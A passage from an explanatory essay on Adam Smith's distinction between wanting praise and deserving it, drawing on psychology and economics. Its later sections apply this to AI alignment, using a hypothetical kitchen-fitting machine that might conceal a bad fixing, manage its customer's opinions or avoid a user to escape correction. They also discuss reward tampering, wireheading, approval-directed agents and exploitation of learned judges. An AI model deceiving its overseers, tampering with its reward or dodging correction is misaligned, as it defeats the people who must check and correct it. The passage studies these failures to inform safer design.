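The same mistake harms people whom spectators wrongly despise. *Observed without Sympathy*, an article on Smith and inequality, compares them to his example of an innocent man accused of a crime, and argues that mistaken spectators can demoralize even people of good moral judgment. A poor man may know that poverty is not a fault and still feel ashamed when others look at him.

### Copying people whom others admire

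In *The evolution of prestige*, the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001) propose an explanation for why people would admire and imitate the successful without expecting favours. They argue that natural selection favoured learners who could identify the most successful people around them and copy them. Selection then favoured flattering and deferring to these people, because deference gave learners time in their company and so a better chance to learn. This deference also helps newcomers, who can watch whom everyone else is watching instead of judging skill themselves.

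The theory can explain Smith's disinterested admirers. The habit of admiring may have evolved because it benefited admirers, even though they aren't calculating anything. Henrich and Gil-White also predicted that prestigious people would be influential "even beyond their domain of expertise". If so, a child could pick up a rich landlord's views on fixings along with his way of making money.

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, tested whether three- and four-year-olds prefer to copy people to whom others pay attention. They distinguish this from copying people who show signs of success, such as wealth or bigger yams, which they did not test. In their first study, 23 children watched a film in which two bystanders looked for ten seconds at one of two adults playing with a toy. The children also saw each adult alone, choosing a snack before the bystanders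 appeared, and afterwards using a new toy, choosing a drink and naming an unfamiliar object. The children made all their own choices after the bystander scene. The odds of their copying an adult were 2.37 times greater if the bystanders had watched her.

In the second study, with 48 children, the bystanders watched a woman either using objects or eating and drinking. Children followed her choices about 69 per cent of the time for the kind of activity the bystanders had watched, but only about 52 per cent of the time for the other kind, no better than chance. In the first study, attention to an adult's play may also have affected children's choices of food and drink, but that estimate was very imprecise. On balance the results count against Henrich and Gil-White's prediction, at least for young children who see someone receive a few seconds of attention.

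Most of the children in the second study couldn't say whom the bystanders had watched. Only 22 named one of the women, and 12 of those were right, about as many as guessing would produce. The children also didn't prefer the watched woman as a playmate. If moral standards spread in the same way, which nobody tested here, a person could adopt one from an admired source without knowing that admiration had influenced them.

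Adults may generalize more. In Fiji, villagers preferred to learn about fishing, yams and medicinal plants from people they considered successful or knowledgeable, and success in one of these fields also attracted learners in the others. Other field research has found no link between people's prestige and their knowledge of plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi reviewed the evidence for the theory in *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019). In an experiment published in 2020, they gave 192 British adults arguments for and against replacing school textbooks with tablets, and varied the prestige of the supposed sources and the relevance of their expertise. Neither reliably affected how accurately people passed the arguments on. The experiment tested memory, so it doesn't show whether people found the prestigious sources more convincing.

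### Excusing them

Smith's claim about vice needs different evidence, because people can copy a rich man's tools without excusing his cheating. In 1955 Monroe Lefkowitz, Robert Blake and Jane Mouton had a man cross a street in Texas against the signal, sometimes in a suit and sometimes in workman's clothes. About three and a half times as many pedestrians followed him when he wore the suit. In 1994 Ronald Mazzella and Alan Feingold pooled the results of mock-jury experiments and found that high social and economic status helped defendants overall, but not for every crime.

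Other results go against Smith. Alison Fragale and colleagues found in 2009 that people recommended harsher punishment for high-status wrongdoers than for low-status ones who had done the same thing, because they were more likely to think the high-status person had meant to do it. Hemant Kakkar, Niro Sivanathan and Matthias Gobel reported in 2020 that observers were more lenient with people who had won their status through respected skill than with people who had won it by intimidation. Smith's conquerors would fall into the second group, but his courtiers, who rose by flattery, fit neither.

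People today also don't seem to mistake wealth for virtue in general. Susan Fiske and colleagues found in 2002 that Americans saw rich people as competent but cold. In later work with Mina Cikara, Fiske found that people took some pleasure in the misfortunes of groups they envied, which is far from the tenfold compassion Smith described. An apprentice with these attitudes would not grow up thinking that Geddes was kind, but he might still assume that a man who had made so much money knew what he was doing with the fixings.

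## Whether wanting to be praiseworthy is self-regarding

A man could judge himself fairly, see past wealth and rank, sincerely want to deserve approval, and still be thinking mainly about himself. He wants to be what Adam Smith calls a proper object of praise. This desire looks self-regarding because it is about what he himself is like.

Sivertsen denies that the desire to be praiseworthy is fundamentally selfish, because it can lead people to give up praise they would otherwise get. That rules out vanity but not self-regard, because someone who gives up praise to keep a good character still keeps something for himself.

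### Three things a rescuer might want

Jean Ross is walking past a frozen pond when a boy falls through the ice. She may go after him because she wants to feel worthy, that is, to think well of herself afterwards. She may want to be worthy, that is, to act as a good person would. Or she may want the boy to live. If she crawls out at once and saves him, she gets all three, and nobody can tell which she wanted. Other outcomes would satisfy only some of these wants.

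| What happens | She feels worthy | She is worthy | The boy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes at once and saves him. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She goes at once but can't reach him in time, and wrongly blames herself. | No | Yes | No |
| She hangs back in fear, a neighbour saves him, and she later remembers the neighbour as having been nearer. | Yes | No | Yes |
| She hangs back, he drowns, and she persuades herself that nobody could have reached him. | Yes | No | No |

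Daniel Batson, who ran the coin experiments, and Laura Shaw offer a way to tell such motives apart in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991). They define an ultimate goal as one that a person wants for itself and so would not bypass. Suppose a neighbour with a ladder gets to the boy first. If Jean wanted him to live, she has what she wanted. If she wanted to feel worthy, she has lost her chance and may be slightly disappointed. If she wanted to be worthy, she needn't be disappointed, because she was ready to go. But she would have been just as worthy if the ladder had been too short to reach him.

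### Moral self-indulgence

In his 1970s essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, the philosopher Bernard Williams examined a charge that utilitarians bring against people who refuse to do terrible things for good ends. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce. In one of Williams's cases, someone invites a man to kill a prisoner and tells him that if he refuses, somebody else will shoot that prisoner and several more. If the man refuses, a utilitarian may accuse him of keeping his hands clean at other people's expense.

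Williams replies that the charge is about a motive, and that the man's refusal doesn't prove he has it. A utilitarian who abandons a dependent for the sake of the general welfare may have it too, if he cares less about other people than about "himself caring about other people". Williams draws the same contrast in love. A man may do something reckless out of his great love for Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan.

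Williams describes the self-indulgent person as someone who stops thinking about what the situation needs and thinks too much about expressing his own generosity, which he enjoys. Williams says this affects what people do as well as what they think about. If Jean were like this, she might insist on crawling out herself even when the neighbour with the ladder had a better chance.

Williams also considers a man who asks what a generous man would do, and then does it. He finds this an odd way to deliberate, and perhaps a sign of an undeveloped moral character, but he doesn't think it self-indulgent, because the man is thinking about an ideal generous person rather than his own generosity. Someone who consults Smith's impartial spectator is doing much the same thing, so this method isn't self-indulgent either, though the desire behind it may be.

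The desire is harder to defend against the charge of being self-regarding, because it concerns the person's own merit. But Williams points out that a person can be aware of his own good qualities without being moved by the thought of them. He allows that people may need some self-esteem to acquire and keep good motives. He also suggests that thinking about one's own virtue may strengthen some virtues, perhaps including courage, and destroy others. Jean may crawl further if she tells herself that she is brave. But a man sitting with a grieving friend stops listening if he starts thinking about how kind he is being.

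In Williams's view, a generous person's basic thought is "I want to help", and "I am a generous man" isn't among his reasons. By that standard, the love of praiseworthiness is self-indulgent if it gives Jean her reason for saving the boy, but not if she already wants to save him and thinks about her own conduct only when she notices that she is hanging back.

### Hurka and the virtue ethicists

In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Thomas Hurka raised a related objection to virtue ethics, the tradition descended from Aristotle that starts from the character a person should have. Many virtue ethicists say that we have reason to be virtuous because virtue is part of flourishing, or living well. Hurka argued that Jean's reason for saving the boy would then ultimately be her own flourishing, and that someone who saved a child for that reason would not be acting virtuously.

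Julia Annas and other virtue ethicists answer that Hurka has confused the reason to become virtuous with the reason for a virtuous act. Flourishing explains why a person should become virtuous, but Jean's reason for going onto the ice is that the boy is drowning. She also can't flourish by treating him as a means to her own flourishing, because flourishing consists partly in caring about others for their own sake. Hurka thinks this makes the theory self-effacing, meaning it implies that people have a reason they shouldn't act on. Virtue ethicists have often made the same complaint about utilitarianism.

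Hurka seems right that the boy's danger is a good enough reason to save him, even if the rescue did nothing for Jean's life as a whole. But the virtue ethicists are right that a person can get some things only by caring about something else, and praiseworthiness is one of them. A spectator who knew Jean's motives would admire her more for wanting to save the boy than for wanting to become admirable. So if she wants to be praiseworthy and understands what deserves praise, she has a reason to become someone who cares about the boy himself.

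She can't do that just by deciding to on the spot. Williams makes a similar point about integrity. He thinks parents can't teach it directly, and can only bring up a child to care genuinely about something and to have the strength to live by it. Jean might likewise come to care more about other people by spending time with them and paying attention to them, even though she began doing so to be a better person.

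Hurka thinks it is good to love one's own good qualities, but that a good attitude is always worth less than the good it is directed towards. Jean should therefore care more about the boy's life than about her courage. This ranking is more useful than a ban on thinking about oneself. Butler and Hume had already shown that enjoying a good deed doesn't make the enjoyment its purpose, and Hurka adds that someone may also want to be virtuous, as long as he wants it in proportion to its value.

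### Is it a fetish to want to do right?

A man who never thinks about his own virtue might still have the wrong kind of concern for doing right. The contemporary philosopher Michael Smith argued this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He began from the fact that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, what she wants to do usually changes too. One explanation is that she wants to do whatever is right, and now believes that something different is right. Michael Smith objected that she would then help her friends only because helping them was right, whereas good people care directly about their friends, honesty and fairness. He called this wish to do right "as such", from which her other desires derive, a fetish. On his own account, a rational person who changes her mind acquires a new direct desire.

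Suppose an outsider persuades Reid that fitting the staircase deserved as much credit as drawing it. If Reid has the fetish, he will ring the newspaper because doing so is right, and he will care about Moffat's annoyance only as part of the argument.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in 1999 that someone can want to do right and also care directly about the people concerned. Wanting to do right can even help produce that care. Reid, for example, might ring the newspaper out of duty and begin to notice how much work Moffat did. Vanessa Carbonell pointed out in 2013 that on one prominent account the morally best people are driven by this desire to do right. If that desire were a fetish, the best people would have a serious moral defect. She thought it more likely that the desire had been misdescribed.

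Paulina Sliwa has argued that a good act deserves full credit only if the person knew it was right and did it partly for that reason. An older example of Barbara Herman's shows why direct concern may not be enough. A kind man sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and goes over to help, but the person may be a thief. A man moved only by kindness has nothing to stop him when the kind act is wrong, so it is a matter of luck whether he does right.

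These replies are convincing when people's feelings or customs mislead them, as Reid's did. But Michael Smith is right about Jean, who would be a strange rescuer if she had to establish that saving the boy was right before she could want to save him. The wish to do right seems most valuable as a check on a person's other desires, and it seems most suspect when it replaces them.

Batson and Shaw note that a person whose ultimate goal is to uphold a principle of justice is neither altruistic nor egoistic, because he isn't ultimately aiming at anyone's welfare. Wanting credit to go where it is due can be a goal of this kind, but it isn't quite the desire Adam Smith described, which is to be praiseworthy. If Reid only wants credit to go where it is due, he will be satisfied if the newspaper corrects the caption before he rings, whereas if he wants to be praiseworthy, he will also want to know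 why he hadn't rung already.

### A model with an audience and a self-image

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), put several of these motives into one equation. In a simplified version, with no payment involved, a person does a good deed if

v + xA + S > C

Here v is the value he places on the good done, A is what he gains from an audience's better opinion of him, and S is what he gains from a better opinion of himself. C is what he gives up by acting, and x is 1 if people will see what he does and 0 if they won't.

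Suppose a joiner is deciding whether to give up a Saturday to redo a bad fixing for free. He values the customer's safety at 3, the audience's approval at 4, his self-image at 3, and his Saturday at 5.

| | v | xA | S | Total | Cost | Does he redo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Unobserved | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Unobserved, and no interest in his self-image | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | No |

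Bénabou and Tirole's term for reputation also covers self-image. They point out that a person's audience can be himself later on, when he remembers what he did better than why he did it.

The gain from an audience depends on what the audience infers. If people think that joiners who redo bad fixings value their customers' safety at 6 on average, and that joiners who leave them value it at 2, then redoing the fixing raises their estimate by 4. Payment can spoil this kind of inference. Suppose the customer offers the unobserved joiner a sum worth 1 to him. He can no longer be sure that he would be doing the work for her sake. If this doubt reduces S from 3 to 0.5, the total is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and he stays at home, although he would have done the work for nothing if she hadn't offered to pay.

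Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 per cent of the women agreed, compared with 30 per cent when they were offered about $7 and 53 per cent when they could give the money to charity. For men, the rates were 28, 37 and 33 per cent. Bénabou and Tirole's model fits these results if women care more than men about seeming caring, to others or to themselves. That difference is their assumption, and the experiment didn't measure it.

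The evidence for an audience term is more direct. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier varied whether other people could see what participants did for a good cause. They found that the wish to be well regarded was an important part of the motive, and that money tended to crowd it out.

In Adam Smith's terms, A represents the love of praise. The value v mostly represents concern for the customer, though Bénabou and Tirole let it include a "joy of giving", which is partly about the giver. S represents the wish to feel worthy, because it depends on what the joiner will believe about himself. Mandeville's secret benefactor, who enjoys contemplating his own worth, is a very good example of this wish. It is easy to mistake S for the love of praiseworthiness, since Bénabou and Tirole introduce self-image by quoting Smith on the impartial spectator.

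The difference matters once the joiner can flatter himself. If he redoes the fixing unobserved, he gets 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. If he leaves it and admits that it is bad, he gets 0. If he could instead leave it and persuade himself that it was sound, with mental effort that subtracts 1, he would get 3 − 1 = 2, which is more than he gets for doing the work. Bénabou and Tirole recognise that people have strong incentives to remember their motives in a self-serving way. People can protect their self-image with even less effort by choosing not to know what harm they are doing.

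If we replace S with a term W, also worth 3, that the joiner gets only if the fixing really is sound, redoing it still gives him 1, but flattering himself gives him −1, so he does the work. Nobody can act on facts he doesn't know, so the difference lies in how the two joiners compare their options beforehand. The joiner with S counts what he will later believe about the fixing, while the joiner with W counts what he now expects to be true of it. The love of praiseworthiness needs a term like W, which the model leaves out.

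### Relief for the victim or credit for the helper

In 1988, Batson and colleagues tried to find out whether people who help want the victim to get relief or want credit for providing it. They were testing the hypothesis that empathy, meaning compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, gives people an ultimate goal of helping that person. The rival explanations were that people who feel empathy help because they expect extra pride if they do, or extra guilt if they don't. Batson and Shaw describe five studies.

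The first experiment put participants in roughly Jean's position when the neighbour arrives with the ladder. They expected to be able to save another person from electric shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Half then learned that, by chance, they wouldn't get to help. Half of each group also learned that, by chance, the other person would no longer receive the shocks. People who had wanted credit should have felt worse when they lost the chance to earn it. Among participants who felt strong empathy, mood improved more when the other person escaped the shocks, whether or not the participant had helped. This pattern didn't appear among those who felt little empathy.

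Three further studies gave some participants an excuse for not helping, which should have reduced helping if people only wanted to avoid guilt. In one, a pledge form showed some participants that only two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help a young woman, and showed others that five had. In another, participants could work for tickets in a $30 raffle or to spare someone shocks, and some could tell themselves they had chosen the raffle because they preferred its kind of puzzle. The excuses reduced helping only among people who felt little empathy.

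One study let people volunteer to take another person's shocks, but only if they passed a test first. Some participants heard that most students failed it. Anyone who wanted to look willing, even to themselves, could volunteer and then not try hard. People with little empathy did worse when they thought the test was difficult, but people with strong empathy did better.

In the last study, participants named the colours of printed words while deciding whether to help an orphaned student who was bringing up her brother and sister. People are slower to name the colour of a word related to what they are thinking about. Among participants with strong empathy, those who helped tended to be slower on words such as "needy" and "adopt", but not on words such as "proud", "praise", "guilt" or "shame".

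Other psychologists have offered explanations that these results don't exclude. In 1989 Kyle Smith and colleagues suggested that helpers look forward to sharing the victim's joy, which they could do whoever provided the relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments by Batson's group that didn't support this idea. The experiments varied whether helpers would hear how the person was getting on, or let people choose whether to hear. In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that people feel empathy for those in whom they see part of themselves, so helping them isn't purely for someone else. Batson's group disputed this with further experiments. Batson's results are good evidence that some helpers don't want credit, but they rely heavily on students' reports of their feelings in situations that lasted a few minutes.

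The studies are less informative about wanting to be worthy than about wanting credit. Someone who wanted to be worthy would also try hard on the difficult test, because a spectator who knew everything would see him failing on purpose. The mood study better separates this motive from concern for the other person, since nobody becomes more praiseworthy when luck spares someone else pain. But a person who wants to be worthy may also be glad when someone escapes pain, and his gladness doesn't show which motive would have made him act.

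### Having moral traits and showing them

In *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002), Karl Aquino and Americus Reed studied motives that outlast a burst of empathy. They defined moral identity as a self-conception organised around moral traits. To choose the traits, they asked 228 business students to list the qualities of a moral person. They combined 376 answers into 19 traits and kept the nine that at least 30 per cent of the students mentioned: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind.

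Aquino and Reed's questionnaire asks people to imagine someone with these traits and then measures two things. Internalization is how important it is to a person to have the traits, and symbolization is how much the person shows them to others, for instance through clothes and hobbies. In their last study, internalization predicted how much high-school students gave to a food drive, but symbolization didn't.

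Symbolization is close to the love of praise, and a later experiment supports the comparison. Karen Winterich and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who scored high on symbolization and low on internalization helped more when they expected recognition. The general link between moral identity and moral behaviour is modest, with an average correlation of about .22 across the 111 studies that Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer pooled in 2016. Gotowiec and van Mastrigt (2019), in *Having versus doing*, still described the separate contributions of internalization and symbolization as unclear.

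The questions used to measure internalization don't distinguish between motives for wanting to be moral, although internalization looks like the love of praiseworthiness. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026), a comparison of 67 countries, again defines it by the importance of possessing moral traits. Respondents say whether being kind is an important part of who they are and whether it would make them feel good. Mandeville's secret benefactor could agree with both, as could someone who wants to be kind because he cares about other people, or someone who wants it for the sake of his character.

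Bock and Tufte (2023) put social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, first among the limitations of existing measures. They point out that Aquino and Reed's questionnaire offers only moral traits, so respondents never have to say whether they would rather be kind or successful. Someone who wanted only to look kind would have a reason to answer that kindness was central to who they were.

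## How deserved approval could be specified for a machine

A questionnaire can leave it unclear whether someone wants to be kind or only to look kind. An engineer who wants a machine to seek approval has to specify which of the two it should aim for, because its software must compute a particular score and use it to choose actions.

Suppose a machine that fits kitchens has hung a cabinet on a bad fixing and is deciding what to do next. Let p stand for any plan it considers. The engineer could have it score plans by any of these ratings:

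Later rating: L(p) = r_after(e(p))

Present rating: P(p) = r_now(m(p))

Ideal rating: I(p) = r_ideal(f(p))

In each line, r is the way a judge turns what she knows, shown in the inner brackets, into a mark out of ten. The customer gives the later rating after the plan has run, based on e(p), the evidence that has reached her by then. The present rating is the mark she would give today, before the machine has influenced her, if she could see m(p), the plan as the machine understands it, including anything it means to hide. The ideal rating is the mark an imaginary judge would give if she knew all the facts, f(p), and had unlimited time to think about them.

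A machine that maximizes the later rating has a love of praise. The other two ratings are attempts to define what it means to deserve praise. Smith's impartial spectator falls somewhere between them. Unlike the customer, he wouldn't favour a plan that saved her money at her neighbour's expense. But *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer* argues that he has the limits of the human imagination.

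### Three plans for a bad fixing

The machine can tell the customer that the fixing is bad and spend a day redoing it. It can close the panel and tell her the fixing is sound. Or it can rehang the cabinet on resin anchors, in positions calculated from how the wall vibrates. Suppose the anchors would hold better than any timber fixing, but she can't follow the calculation. The marks in the table are invented.

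| Plan | Later rating | Present rating | Ideal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the bad fixing and redo it | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Hide the bad fixing | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Use the resin anchors | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The later rating favors hiding the problem, because the customer gets a handsome kitchen with no delay and no bad news. If she waited three years to rate the work, the cabinet might have fallen and she might give a lower mark. But a long wait also gives the machine a reason to control what she finds out in the meantime, for instance by propping up the cabinet just before an inspector arrives.

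Under the present rating, the judge sees the plan as the machine does, so it can't hide its intention from her. She gives concealment a 1, even though it would please her if it worked, so the machine owns up. It also rejects the resin anchors, which would have served her better, because its explanation of them baffles her. Her caution is reasonable, since a machine that had miscalculated might give an equally baffling explanation.

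The ideal rating ranks the plans correctly only because the table includes marks that nobody could obtain. In practice the machine would have to guess them. If it trusts its own calculations too much, it may guess that an ideal judge would give the anchors a 9 when they will in fact fail, and it will have no reason to listen when the customer objects.

The present rating has a loophole too. A machine that never tests the wall doesn't know that the fixing is bad, so m(p) contains nothing for her to condemn. People use a similar loophole when they choose not to find out whom their choices hurt. The machine's loophole is narrower, because leaving the wall untested is also a plan, and she would rate it lower if the machine understood why the test mattered.

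### Judging the future by today's standard

The case for the present rating comes largely from Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), an essay on how to point a machine reliably at what people want. Demski begins with wireheading. The term recalls a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and did so to the neglect of food and sleep. A machine that maximizes its reward signal has a similar incentive to take over whatever produces the signal. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because designers can avoid it by having the machine evaluate each plan with its current utility function (its formula for scoring outcomes), instead of predicting the function's later output.

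*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program weights each step at 0.9 of the one before, so that a steady score of s per step adds up to 10s. Honest play that averages 0.6 per step then totals 6. After the edit, every position would score 1, for a total of 10, so a program that scores the future with whatever function it will have by then makes the edit. A program that scores the future with its current function expects its edited successor to play carelessly. If the successor would average 0.1 by that function, the edit yields a total of only 1, and the program leaves its function alone.

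Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They also show that using the current function isn't enough, because the program must also predict how an edit would change its own later play. A program that didn't would be indifferent to editing itself and might do so by accident.

The idea is older than either work. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes notes that Demski credited it to Daniel Dewey, who credited Nick Hay. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed agents that maximize a utility function they don't know at the start, provided their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it.

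Demski's hard problem of wireheading arises when the machine has to learn from a person what is good, because it can then deceive or flatter her instead of tampering with its own code. His answer is to put the person's judgment inside the machine's decision process, in the role that the current utility function plays in the chess program. Byrnes illustrates the parallel with the example of a plan to brainwash the supervisor. She would approve of the plan once it had worked, but she would generally disapprove of it now, so the machine has no reason to carry it out.

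The word "generally" is needed because the parallel is imperfect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analysed agents that judge by their current reward function, and its proofs assume that this function has no direct effect on the world. A person's opinions do affect the world. If the customer loses confidence in the machine, she will send it away with the kitchen half finished, which is bad even by her present standards. The machine would therefore still gain something by managing her opinion. It refrains because she would object to being managed, and it would flatter a customer who was happy to be flattered.

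Today's judge may also be mistaken and need correcting. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles.

An ordinary reward-maximizing agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects everything. An agent that judges by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A third agent plans as if its current reward function will stay in place, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek her out. On this grid, the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended.

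The kitchen machine needs something like that indifference. Otherwise, if today's customer distrusts cheap brackets, the machine might keep her from reading the tests that would change her mind.

Another of their designs lets the judge learn without letting the machine steer what she learns. The agent predicts the reward function its user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then optimizes that function. For the kitchen machine, the customer's "unmanipulated" judgment could mean the one she would make if the machine had spent the past year only answering her questions. This helps when the machine has lived with her for so long that it has influenced all her opinions. But the machine may ignore a correction she actually makes because she wouldn't have made it in the imagined year.

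### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the agents Demski had in mind. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to actually rate an action, so he can oversee many such agents.

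Arthur scores single actions and doesn't plan ahead to raise his future ratings. To brainwash Hugh gradually, he would need a series of steps that Hugh would each approve on reflection. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes on the debate, records a doubt about whether this differs much from pursuing a goal, since Arthur is still maximizing something. How much it differs depends partly on what counts as one action. "Tighten this screw" leaves little room for scheming, but Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action, and Arthur could do that in many ways.

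The size of Hugh's ratings also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. He believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, the expected rating is 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for a detour, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour. Hugh has the same opinion about which action is best in both cases, but only the second set of ratings reflects how bad a mistake would be. Christiano adds that Hugh can give a lower rating to any action that was too risky given what Arthur knew.

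The main drawback is that Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. In chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. The resin anchors fail for this reason.

Christiano's remedy is to make the overseer more capable. Because the rating is hypothetical, Arthur can estimate what Hugh would say with many assistants, powerful computers, the benefit of hindsight and far more time than the decision is worth. Hugh can also judge small steps in Arthur's reasoning instead of only its result. An approval-directed agent can also help Hugh oversee its more capable successor. In the kitchen, the machine could estimate what mark the customer would give after a week with her sister the joiner and a rig for testing anchors. If that raises the mark from 3 to 8, the machine uses the anchors, without anyone having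 to imagine a perfect judge.

In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as the people they serve. He thinks those people needn't be quite as clever as their machines, as long as a person could evaluate in a few days a decision the machine makes in seconds.

That may hold for anchors, but Byrnes doubts that it holds for frontier research. His example is a machine that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never heard of. The machine's internal imitation of the supervisor would not know how to judge the plan. Byrnes also doubts that iterated distillation and amplification (the IDA of his title), Christiano's scheme for training such agents, would work well. He still sees promise in the agents themselves, and thinks human pride is a working example of something similar.

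A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests rewarding the machine for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow, since the machine must have built its strange new concept from more familiar ones. This would help because a supervisor who can repeat the steps can also find a mistake in them. But it would also reward false explanations that are easy to follow, and it may fail to reward sound plans that have no short explanation.

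### A judge learned from examples

No living customer could judge every plan the machines consider. Byrnes points out that even one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so a workforce of machines would need billions or trillions of judgments. Those judgments have to come from a model trained on people's judgments, and the model may learn the wrong thing.

Demski gives the example of a system that learns to recognise bridge-building from labelled examples. If it judges by what its camera shows, it can get a positive result by playing the camera a video of a bridge going up. Trainers can label such tricks as failures, but they can't foresee them all. Judging by a model of the physical world rules out this trick for the right reason, because in that model a video isn't a bridge. But the system could still learn "whatever people labelled as a bridge in training" instead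 of "a bridge", since the first always fits the labels at least as well. More labels can't rule out the wrong idea, because a label that counted against it would have to mark the same example as both a success and a failure.

The kitchen machine could likewise learn to value whatever fixings its trainers call sound, when they meant it to value fixings that are sound. If they once approved a bad fixing because a panel hid it, the unintended goal fits their ratings better than the intended one.

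As a tentative remedy, Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. The trainers could ask the machine to consider a cabinet in a house that no one will inspect, and tell it that fixing the cabinet soundly would still be better. Like Smith's examples of unseen merit, such a case separates caring about the work from caring about how it is judged. For this to work with unfamiliar plans, the machine must describe its own concepts in terms people understand, and Demski doesn't claim to know how it could.

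A small error in the learned judge can also have large effects when a machine searches for plans that score well. *Robust Delegation* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose the judge correctly gives low scores to 499 in every 500 plans to hide a bad fixing, but gives the other one a 10. If the machine considers ten such plans and the errors are unrelated, it has about a 2 per cent chance of finding one that wrongly scores 10. If it considers a thousand, the chance rises to about 86 per cent, even though the judge is no less accurate. If the machine finds such a plan, it will prefer it to an honest report that scores 7.

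Christiano is more hopeful, arguing in *Act based agents* that a machine needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of its killing them. Many imperfect models of a person would also lead a machine to ask her what to do and not to manipulate her, so she could correct the remaining errors. He also wants the search itself to be approval-directed, so that Arthur considers a line of thought only if Hugh would approve of his considering it. Hugh wouldn't approve of a hunt for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, so this would remove most of the thousand plans before the judge scored them, if the judge recognised the hunt. The judge's errors would still matter, though, because the same learned judge would do both the recognising and the scoring.

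### Judges that nobody can ask

A learned judge can at least be compared with the person it imitates. An ideal judge doesn't exist, so nobody can collect her ratings or check a machine's guesses against them. But she needn't share the customer's ignorance or the prejudices of Reid's town.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for defining what is good by describing how someone could find it out. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown further together, and it would act on those wishes where they agree. But the wishes may agree on very little, much as two of Firth's ideal observers might react differently to the same act. The outcome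 could also depend on the order in which people learned things. If the machine reported that our wiser selves wanted something we found appalling, we couldn't tell whether this was an insight or a mistake in the extrapolation.

Christiano worries that very long reflection might change the judge in unwelcome ways. Someone who spent ages on a question in a thought experiment might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. That answer would be somewhat less wise but easier to predict, and the real Hugh can sometimes spend those hours and give it himself.

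Engineers could also use changes in a person's real judgments to infer which way an ideal judgment would probably go. They could record the customer's mark for the resin anchors after an hour, after a day with her sister, and after a week with the test rig. Marks of 3, 5 and 8 would suggest that her first mark was low because she knew too little about the anchors. If her marks rose and fell depending on who had spoken to her last, the machine would have no good reason to claim that an ideal judge would approve. But this procedure can correct only errors that more time and information would fix. To catch a prejudice that a whole town shares, the engineers would also have to ask an outsider, as Sen would.

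A newspaper commentary, Il Foglio's *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026), suggests that something like Smith's spectator may already exist. It likens the spectator to a language model, because his judgments rest on experience of how other people judge. It describes morality as imitative, which it says explains why people with very different codes are all convinced they are doing right. The comparison fits Smith's account of how a judge acquires standards, but it leaves out the desire to meet them. It is also open to Elliot's objection, since a model trained on the newspapers of Reid's town would pick up the town's prejudices.

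## What training on ratings shows about earned and unearned approval

Engineers already train language models on approval, so there is some evidence about whether a model learns to merit a good rating or only to get one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of a model's answers and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. Engineers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. This is closest to the later rating in the kitchen example, because the judge sees only the finished work.

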